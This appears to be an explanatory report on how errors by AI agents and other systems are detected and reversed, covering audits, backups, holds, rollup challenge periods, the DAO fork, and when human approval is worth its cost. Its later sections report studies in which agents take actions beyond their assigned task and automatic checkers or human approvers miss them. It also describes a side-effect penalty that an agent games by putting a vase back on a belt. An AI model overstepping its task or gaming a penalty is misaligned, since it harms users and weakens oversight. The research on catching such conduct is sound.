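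These checks work when an error changes the amount of activity. The retailer's agents make 48,000 changes on a normal day too, so an alarm that counts changes would not go off while they follow a faulty instruction. It would also have missed the agent in the parts catalogue, which rounded only about five prices a day.

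## Finding errors sooner and delaying their effects

A nightly comparison with the suppliers' contracts would have shortened L by finding the rounded prices after the first day. Other remedies shorten R by making the repair faster. The rest lengthen W, either by keeping clean copies for longer or by delaying when other people act on a mistake.

### Comparing records and testing rules

Reconciliation compares data with a second record from an independent source. If an error makes the two records differ, L is at most the interval between comparisons. Sometimes comparing totals is enough. If Public Health England had compared its daily count of Covid cases with the number of positive results the laboratories reported, it would probably have noticed the missing cases within a day or two instead of a week. But the second record must not share the error. If the parts manufacturer's order system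 copies its prices from the catalogue, the two will match even when the prices are wrong.

Google recommends running such checks within and between a service's databases, using programs separate from the service. Its engineers argue that after enough redesigns and added features, no one fully understands how all the data fits together.

Software can also test data against a rule the data must always satisfy, such as that an invoice's total equals the sum of its lines, which can reduce L to minutes. Writing a rule about what must stay the same is often easier than predicting what will go wrong. Few people would think to forbid rounding to two decimal places, but a rule that tidying descriptions must not change any price would have caught the agent's error on day 1. Google's *Reliable Data Processing with Minimal Toil* (2021) adds that written validation tests are easier to repeat than one-off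 checks at launch, and that they document what the team considers correct.

### Random audits

Where software can't make the comparison, a person can check a random sample. If a fraction f of the records is wrong and someone checks n of them, the chance of catching at least one error is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Each sampled record is correct with probability 1 − f, and the audit finds no errors only if all n are correct.

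| Share of records that are wrong | Chance of catching one in 100 records | In 3,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 26% |

A 95% chance takes about 3/f records, however large the catalogue is, provided it is much larger than the sample.

Suppose the parts catalogue has 50,000 entries and a clerk compares 100 random prices a day with the contracts, which takes 50 minutes at 30 seconds each. The agent adds five wrong prices a day, so each day's check is more likely to find one than the last. The clerk has about an even chance of finding one by day 12 and a 95% chance by day 24, before the first clean backup expires and before the invoices go out on day 30.

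Sampling only the records the agent has changed finds errors much faster, but it requires a log of those changes. If the agent edits 500 records a day, a sample of 100 has about a two-thirds chance of including a wrong price on the first day.

The formula assumes that the clerk recognises every error in the sample. If the clerk misses half of them, checking 3,000 records gives a 78% chance of finding at least one error, instead of 95%. A clerk who looks at a price of €0.03 without opening the contract will miss almost all of them.

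### Testing the checks and the backups

When a check finds nothing for months, either the data is clean or the check doesn't work. Planting a mistake on purpose, called a seeded error, can show which. Wu used this method to discover the checks that ran no code, and the dangerous command in Anthropic's approval experiment was also a seeded error.

Seeded errors can also give a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. If a manager plants 50 wrong prices and reviewers find 40 of them, the reviewers are catching about 80%. If they also find 12 real errors, there were probably about 15, and three are still there. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. People tend to plant errors they can easily imagine, so the true number remaining is probably higher. The manager also has to keep a list of the planted errors and correct them all before anyone sends an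 invoice.

Teams can shorten R by practicing restores. In *How Can We Make Data Integrity Easy?*, Ratnapala (2022) argues that companies need recovery rather than backups, and that recovery takes plans and tests, which many companies put off. A rehearsal at GitLab would have revealed the empty backup folder and the slow disks.

A rehearsal also measures R, so a company can work out how much of the window is left for noticing a mistake. The manufacturer would need to practise fetching individual prices from many different backups, because restoring the whole catalogue, though quicker to rehearse, wouldn't be the repair it needs.

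### Copies that reach further back

Tiered retention keeps recent copies close together in time and older ones further apart. A company that keeps 24 daily copies is sure to have a clean one for 23 days after a mistake. If it instead keeps 7 daily, 5 weekly and 12 monthly copies, the 24 copies go back a year, and it is sure to have a clean one for about 11 months.

The drawback is that the older copies are further apart. The last clean copy for a mistake made six months ago could be almost a month older than the mistake, so it would lack some good changes. This would hardly have mattered for the parts catalogue. A monthly copy from before day 1 would have held the old price of all 50 records that the company could no longer recover from its daily backups, unless a buyer had changed the price in the meantime. But tiered retention would not have helped the company recall the invoices, because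 it extends only the part of W that depends on copies.

An ordinary database replica receives a bad change within seconds, but a company can deliberately keep a replica behind, for example by six hours. If an agent deletes a table at noon, the delayed replica still has it until 6 p.m. Someone has to notice the error and pause the replica before then, but the repair can take as long as necessary. A delayed replica also shortens R because it is already a working database, so nobody has to rebuild one from a backup. A six-hour delay would not help with an error that takes weeks to surface.

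### Trial periods and holds

In a staged release, which engineers call canarying, a company gives a new version of an agent to a few users first. The new version's mistakes can't yet have harmed anyone outside the trial, so for most users the reversal window hasn't started.

A trial gives false assurance if it ends before people have had time to notice its errors. Suppose people notice half of an agent's errors within 14 days, following the exponential curve used earlier. A seven-day trial would then expose only 29% of them. If the team initially put the chance of such an error in the new version at 20%, a clean trial should lower its estimate only to 15%. A two-week trial on one line of the catalogue would have shown no errors, because the company sent no invoices until day 30. A trial needs to run past the event that would reveal the error, such as an invoice run or the end of a quarter.

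The trial also has to include enough cases. If an error affects one order in 1,000 and the trial covers 700 orders, the audit formula gives only about an even chance that any of them contains the error.

A hold delays the harm by keeping the company's outgoing emails, payments and orders in a queue for a fixed time before they are sent, while staff can still delete them. This lengthens W by the same amount of time, and it covers effects outside the company that no backup can reverse.

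But a hold can lengthen L. The manufacturer's accountant was looking into a drop in margins, which presumably appeared only after the invoices had gone out. Holding the invoices for ten days would probably have delayed the discovery by ten days. The hold would have helped only if someone had compared the invoices with the contracts before releasing them.

### Seven days to prove fraud

Ethereum is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, which makes it slow and expensive to use. An optimistic rollup processes transactions elsewhere and posts the results to Ethereum in batches. *Optimistic Rollups*, a guide on Ethereum's website, explains that the rollup treats each batch as valid unless somebody proves otherwise within a challenge period of roughly seven days. Anyone moving money from the rollup back to Ethereum has to wait until the period ends.

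A challenger's evidence is the transaction data, which the operator must also publish on Ethereum. Some rollups publish it in a form that other computers may delete after about 18 days, well after the challenge period ends. The challenger uses the data to repeat the calculation. If the results differ, the operator splits the calculation in half, the challenger picks the half that looks wrong, and they continue until they disagree about a single step. A program on Ethereum then runs that step to settle the dispute. The program can also delete the false result and take the operator's deposit, part of which goes to the challenger.

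The condition L + R ≤ W is part of the reasoning behind the seven days. In *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks*, L2BEAT, which assesses rollups, considers what happens if a majority of the computers that run Ethereum block a challenger's messages. It allows 24 hours to detect the blocking, five days to agree on and install a version of Ethereum that shuts out the culprits, and one day to finish the dispute, which adds up to exactly seven days.

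An attacker could also use up the week with many short delays. A dispute may need about 35 moves from the honest side, so delaying each by roughly five hours would be enough.

In April 2026 L2BEAT lowered its minimum to five days for rollups at an intermediate stage of development, which still rely on a council with emergency powers. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* leaves the majority attack out of the calculation and allows one day for bribery and four for network failures. It also says that the rollup Arbitrum One had been running with 6 days and 8 hours by mistake, because its settings assumed a new Ethereum block every 13 seconds and the interval had since fallen to 12.

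#### Why anyone keeps watching

A rollup needs only one honest watcher, but that watcher has to keep checking even when nothing goes wrong. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) models this "verifier's dilemma". A watcher earns a reward only by catching an error, so if errors never occur, it has no reason to keep paying for the checks. Each watcher may also assume that another is checking. The people who approved an agent's requests more readily as a session went on may have been responding to something similar.

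One solution is to pay for the checking itself. *Proof of Diligence* (Rana, Bala and Tyagi, 2024) describes a network of ten operators who watch two rollups and earn rewards by continuously proving that they have checked the results.

*Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025) proposes random tests, which work much like seeded errors. The program on Ethereum occasionally picks a registered watcher, who must submit two intermediate values from the latest calculation before a deadline or pay a penalty. In Lee's model, penalties under $1,000 and tests in fewer than 1% of rounds can be enough to keep everyone watching. The model assumes rational watchers with identical costs, and a lazy watcher could perhaps get the two values from somebody else.

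### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. On 17 June 2016 an attacker stole from it using withdrawal requests that called themselves before finishing, which made the program pay out the same money repeatedly. People noticed while the theft was still going on. Buterin (2016), in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*, told users the same day that the ether, Ethereum's currency, had gone into a new fund that the attacker couldn't withdraw from for about 27 days. The detection latency L was less than a day, and the public ledger showed exactly where the money was, but nobody on Ethereum had the authority to take it back.

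Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, relayed a proposal to freeze the money first and decide what to do with it later. A week after the theft, Szilágyi (2016) wrote in *DAO Wars* that agreement was taking a surprising amount of debate. Hacking Distributed (2016) expected the freeze to start on 30 June. Two days before that, Lange (2016) warned in *Security Alert* that the freeze had a flaw attackers could use to slow down the whole network. The freeze never took effect.

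On 15 July, Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork* that no single body, including the Ethereum Foundation, could make the decision, and announced a community vote to set the default in the Foundation's main software. Five days later, most of the network switched to a new version. According to *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016), the change moved about 12 million ether to a program from which investors could reclaim their money, and roughly 85% of the computing power that processed transactions followed it. This was closer to a compensating action than to the full rollback Fortune (2016) calls it, because it moved the money out of particular accounts and left a month of everyone else's transactions in place.

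R was 33 days, more than the 27-day lock. The DAO fork still came in time because the attacker could not even begin withdrawing the money until mid-July. One reply to L2BEAT's timeline points out how long the fork took, which makes five days for a similar decision look optimistic. But people might have decided faster if the deadline had been closer.

#### A council that could act

In April 2026 a smaller group responded to a theft much faster. BeInCrypto's *Arbitrum Security Council Blocks KelpDAO Hacker From 30,766 ETH* reports that attackers took about $292 million from KelpDAO on 18 April and an outside investigator posted about it roughly an hour later. Late on 20 April, Arbitrum's Security Council froze the part of the money that was on its network, which The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) valued at about $71 million, or about a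 quarter of the total.

Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that the council briefly changed a program so that it could move the money as if the thief had sent it. Releasing the money requires a separate vote, so the council could freeze it within about two days and leave the slower decision to a larger group. Most commenters on the forum welcomed the result, but several asked what would stop the council from using the same power against anyone else, since it had published no criteria for when it could act.

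### What a hold costs

Holds slow work down, but usually less than they seem to. A two-day hold delays each invoice by two days without reducing the number a company can send in a week, and other work can continue in the meantime. On a rollup, people can build on a batch that is still open to challenge, but they risk losing their results if the batch turns out to be false.

People who can't wait a week for their money can pay a fee to a liquidity provider, which pays them at once and collects the withdrawal later. The provider can recalculate the transactions first, so it takes little risk. Better evidence can also shorten the hold. Base's *Overview* says that its rollup cut the standard wait from seven days to five in June 2026, partly to reduce these fees, and that withdrawals backed by two different kinds of proof take one day. Similarly, the manufacturer could send each invoice as soon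 as software had matched its prices with the contracts, and hold only the rest.

Some effects can't be delayed. Holding the messages to Covid contacts for two days would have used up much of the time in which isolating could still prevent infections.

### Errors that nobody thought to check for

Checks mostly find errors that their writers anticipated, and Wu's checks covered the causes of few of the incidents. This is a serious objection to relying on rules alone, but it applies less to the other remedies. A person comparing a random record with its contract may notice an error of a kind nobody foresaw, and an old backup is useful whatever the error was.

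Rollup designers face the same problem, because the system for proving fraud can have bugs too. *Disclosing two fault proof system vulnerabilities*, from the rollup developer Optimism, describes two cases in which an unusually large input could have stopped the system from checking a transaction. Nobody had exploited either one. Optimism says it assumes such bugs exist, so it adds a further delay after each dispute, during which monitoring can expose a wrong verdict and people can cancel it.

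Optimism's fraud-proof system went live on 10 June 2024, but bugs forced a return to results from trusted parties on 16 August. L2BEAT's *Stages update* points out that the foundation with the power to switch off the proofs could do so, post a false result, bribe four of the 13 council members not to intervene, and take all the money after seven days.

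## When the ability to undo can replace prior approval

Checks, longer retention and holds all raise the chance of reversing a mistake in time. If that chance is high enough, a company can let an agent act first and correct any mistakes afterwards, without paying someone to approve each action.

The strongest argument for replacing prior approval with the ability to undo is that most agent actions are minor and recoverable. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's February 2026 study appeared irreversible, so a person who approved every action would spend almost all their time on ones that could be undone. About 80% of the actions also came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and a person seemed to be involved in some way in 73%. The 73% figure is probably too high, because the model that made these estimates sometimes recorded human involvement where there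 was none.

The 0.8% may not apply to other kinds of work. Nearly half of the actions were software engineering, where version control keeps the old files, and the sample counted every repeated file edit separately. Waghmare and Sufi gave draft ratings to 203 tools that can do more than read data, and classed 115 of them as irreversible. They also replayed 1,209 recorded runs of harmless test tasks to see how often an agent would have had to ask for approval. A rule based on reversibility, which also checked for possible data leaks, produced 1,904 requests. A rule that only separated reading from writing produced 1,895, so the reversibility rule would not have saved any work in those tasks.

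### A rule for one action

Suppose an action has a chance p of being a mistake, and people reverse a mistake in time with probability q. A mistake costs h if they reverse it in time and H if they don't. The average mistake then costs

q·h + (1 − q)·H,

and an agent that acts without approval loses p times that amount per action. An approver who catches a share m of the mistakes saves m times that loss. If each approval costs a, including the approver's time and the delay, approval pays when

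a < m·p·(q·h + (1 − q)·H).

This rule is an illustration, and a company will rarely know the inputs well. For example, an action might have a 1% chance of being a mistake. The mistake would cost $50 if reversed in time and $20,000 otherwise, and each approval would cost $5.

| Reversed in time, q | Caught by approver, m | Expected loss without approval | Approval saves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
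| 0.99 | 0.5 | $2.50 | $1.25 | Undo is enough |
| 0.77 | 0.5 | $46 | $23 | Approval pays |
| 0.77 | 0.1 | $46 | $4.60 | Neither is adequate |

The 0.77 comes from the exponential curve used earlier, with a 30-day window. In the last row, approval costs more than it saves, but the company still expects to lose $46 on every action. It would need another safeguard, such as an automatic check or a hold, or it could choose not to give the agent the task.

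If the approver catches half of the mistakes, approval costs more than it saves once q exceeds about 95%, which requires a 61-day window on the same curve. The result also depends heavily on H, the cost of an unreversed mistake. If H were $2,000 instead of $20,000, approval would save only about $2.50 per action at a q of 77%.

Prior approval of minor actions is hard to justify even when it is cheap. Suppose 1% of file edits are mistaken, and 99% of those mistakes are caught in time to reverse. A mistake costs $2 if reversed and $100 otherwise. An approver who caught every mistake would save only 3 cents per edit, while 16 seconds of that person's time, at $30 an hour, costs 13 cents.

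### How many mistakes approvers catch

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. The volunteers took a median of 16 seconds to answer a plain approval request. In one scenario, the user has told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing what went into the file.

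Each volunteer saw one of four versions of the request:

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests caught | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

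With more information, people caught more unsafe requests, but they took longer and refused more harmless ones. The rule above leaves out the cost of those refusals, which a company should add to *a*. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the combined effect stated, people missed 28% of the requests that were unsafe because of earlier steps, compared with 18% of those where the problem was visible in the request itself.

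In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who didn't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overstepped the task. But 30 of the 34 people in that group allowed the agent to phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do. Some of them may have welcomed the call.

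A second group decided on only ten of the actions, including all seven excessive ones, because an automatic reviewer had already allowed the rest. They blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions. Having fewer requests therefore didn't make them visibly more careful, although 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone. A third group set rules in advance and blocked the least. They mostly told the agent to ask each time, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions it asked about.

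In both studies, a large share of the requests were bad. Real mistakes are much rarer, so the lower catch rates in Anthropic's experiment, with one dangerous command per session, may be closer to normal use. In the second and third rows of the first table, an approver who catches 17% of mistakes, as those testers did early in a session, saves about $7.90 per action. After 50 requests, the testers caught 5%, and at that rate approval saves $2.30 per action, which is less than its $5 cost.

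An approver also adds less when software has already checked the action. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the commands that the company tested on people, and those people caught only six of the 116 commands the checker missed. So m would be about 5% for a company that already uses such a checker.

Many approval requests give people little information to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

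### Why subtle mistakes defeat both

An approver who sees a price change from €0.0349 to €0.03 among 500 tidied records will probably accept it. For the same reason, nobody notices it in the catalogue for weeks. Subtle mistakes therefore tend to lower both m and q, so using averages in the rule can exaggerate the benefit of approval.

Suppose half of an agent's mistakes are obvious and half are subtle, with the same costs as before:

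| Kind of mistake | Reversed in time, q | Caught by approver, m | Approval saves per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| All obvious | 0.99 | 0.9 | $2.25 |
| All subtle | 0.55 | 0.1 | $9.03 |
| Half of each | 0.77 on average | 0.5 on average | $5.64 |

The last row has the same averages as the earlier example, where approval saved $23. Here it saves less than $6, because the approver mostly catches mistakes that people would have reversed anyway. After paying for approval, the company still expects to lose about $41 per action, almost all of it from subtle mistakes. Comparing prices with the contracts would help more than adding a second approver.

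The rule also treats each action separately, although later actions may build on an earlier mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this in a simple model. If a share s of actions goes unreviewed, a review costs c and an unreviewed action does expected harm h, the average cost per action is

c(1 − s) + h·s(1 + βs),

where β measures how strongly unreviewed errors feed into one another. When h is less than c, the best share is (c − h)/(2βh), up to a maximum of 1. With β at 1.5, the company should leave 78% of actions unreviewed if h is 30% of the cost of a review, but only 8% if h is 80% of it. The model assumes that reviewers catch everything, so it makes review look better than it is.

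An agent could also ask a person only when it is likely to be wrong. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask? (2026)* compares the expected loss when a robot acts on its own diagnosis of a failure with the expected loss when it first asks a person who answers correctly 80% of the time. If the robot's diagnosis is right 40% of the time, the expected loss is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking, so it should ask. If its diagnosis is right 80% of the time, the figures are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. Making this choice requires knowing how accurate the robot is, but the agents that operated desktop applications recognised fewer than half of their own errors.

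### What developers recommend

Developers generally reserve approval for actions that look consequential. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can edit files in the project folder unchecked, because the user can review those edits through version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere go to an automatic checker unless a rule already allows them. In Anthropic's tests, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. In the missed cases examined, the checker usually identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented.

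In August 2026, Anthropic still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and it doesn't offer the checker as a replacement for careful human review of critical infrastructure. But it opposes laws that would require a person to approve every action, arguing that people should instead be able to monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if people can use it with fewer interruptions, but the evidence on human approvers supports part of its argument.

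*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes similar arrangements at other companies. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks before taking actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch it work on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Amazon's agent service can ask a person to confirm an action or let them change its details. Microsoft argues for sending only high-impact or uncertain actions to a reviewer.

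People may also review plans more critically than single actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual requests, according to Anthropic, although they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. If an approval costs $5, approving one plan for 50 actions also reduces the cost to 10 cents per action. But the rounding wouldn't appear in a plan to "standardise the catalogue".

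These arrangements depend on how an action looks when the agent proposes it. If the parts catalogue were a file in the project folder, Claude Code would allow the edit that rounded the prices without a check. Version control would keep the old prices, but it wouldn't recall the invoices sent with the rounded ones.

### The value of keeping an option open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when its future value is uncertain. They showed that development is less attractive when it can't be undone, even to someone who doesn't mind risk, because preserving the area leaves the choice open until more is known.

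Suppose an agent proposes deleting old supplier records, which would save $1,000 in storage. There is a 10% chance that an auditor will need them, in which case losing them would cost $5,000. Deleting them now has an expected benefit of $500. Keeping them for another month costs $50, but the company could find out in that time whether the auditor needs them, and delete them only if the auditor doesn't. Waiting has an expected benefit of $850.

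If nobody asks the auditor during that month, the company deletes the records anyway and the expected benefit falls to $450, less than if it had deleted them at once. In this example, waiting is better only if the chance of finding out in time is above 12.5%. A 30-day soft delete has value only if someone might learn of a mistake within the 30 days. The option to undo an error has almost no value if the error surfaces only in a yearly audit, even though the system lists the action as reversible for a month.

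### Control in advance and correction afterwards

Lawmakers face a similar choice between regulation, which restricts a risky activity in advance, and liability, which makes people pay for harm afterwards. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identifies four considerations in choosing between them: who knows more about the risk, whether those responsible could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and how much each system costs to run.

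Requiring approval before an agent acts resembles regulation, while undoing its mistakes afterwards resembles liability. Undo takes less administrative work, because an approver has to look at every action while a repair team deals only with mistakes. It can also work better when the people who see the results know more than the approver. For example, an accountant who sees the invoices may understand the effect of a price change better than the person who approved it. Prior approval looks better when the harm is too large to repair or, in the legal case, when those responsible would probably escape a lawsuit. The equivalent for an agent is a mistake that nobody notices in time to undo it.

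The comparison with liability is limited, because liability also gives people a reason to be careful before any harm happens. A backup gives an agent no such reason and may make its user less careful.

Shavell (1984) finds in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators lack information and liability doesn't reach everyone who causes harm. Similarly, a company could require approval before an agent sends invoices but let it edit descriptions freely, while keeping backups of both.

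### Predicting delayed effects

A program that decides when an agent should ask for approval has to judge an action before all its effects appear. Researchers faced this problem when designing impact measures, which reduce an agent's reward when it causes unnecessary side effects. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares the current state with a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing.

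If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent can have an incentive to undo its own work. In one test, a vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break at the end. The agent gets a reward for taking the vase off. It then keeps receiving a penalty because the vase would have broken if the agent had not acted, so it puts the vase back on the belt.

To avoid this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the current state with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. But this comparison misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact immediately afterwards, so the agent receives no penalty. When the vase breaks two steps later, skipping the latest action would not have prevented it, so again there is no penalty.

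Their solution simulates the future twice, once from the current state and once from the baseline, with the agent doing nothing further in either. The vase breaks in the first simulation but not in the second, so the agent receives the penalty when it puts the vase on the belt. An earlier method compared the two simulations at a single future step and missed anything that happened later. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every step, giving later steps less weight. If the weight falls by 1% per step, permanent damage that begins after two steps counts for 98% of its full value, and damage that begins after 300 steps counts for 5%.

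They also measure how many states the agent can still reach, which suits the parts catalogue well. A simulation that included the backup schedule and the invoice run would show that undoing a price change becomes much harder after day 30, so the program could ask for approval on day 1.

Such a simulation needs an accurate model of what happens next. Krakovna and colleagues had a perfect model because they tested small grid worlds, and they say their exact method is impractical for anything more complex. "Doing nothing" can also be a poor baseline. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing causes a crash that would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling it.

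POLAR, the system by Kang and colleagues, uses a simpler test for agents that handle tasks such as airline bookings. Before an action runs, it looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse it, using a list that people wrote in advance. It scores the sequence by its weakest step and blocks the action if the score is below 0.80. Average task scores rose in eight of 18 combinations of model and task type, but the model that did best on airline tasks without POLAR did worse with it on all three task types. The task scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm. POLAR also checks only the current state, so it could approve a booking that the customer can cancel today even if the right to cancel ends tomorrow.
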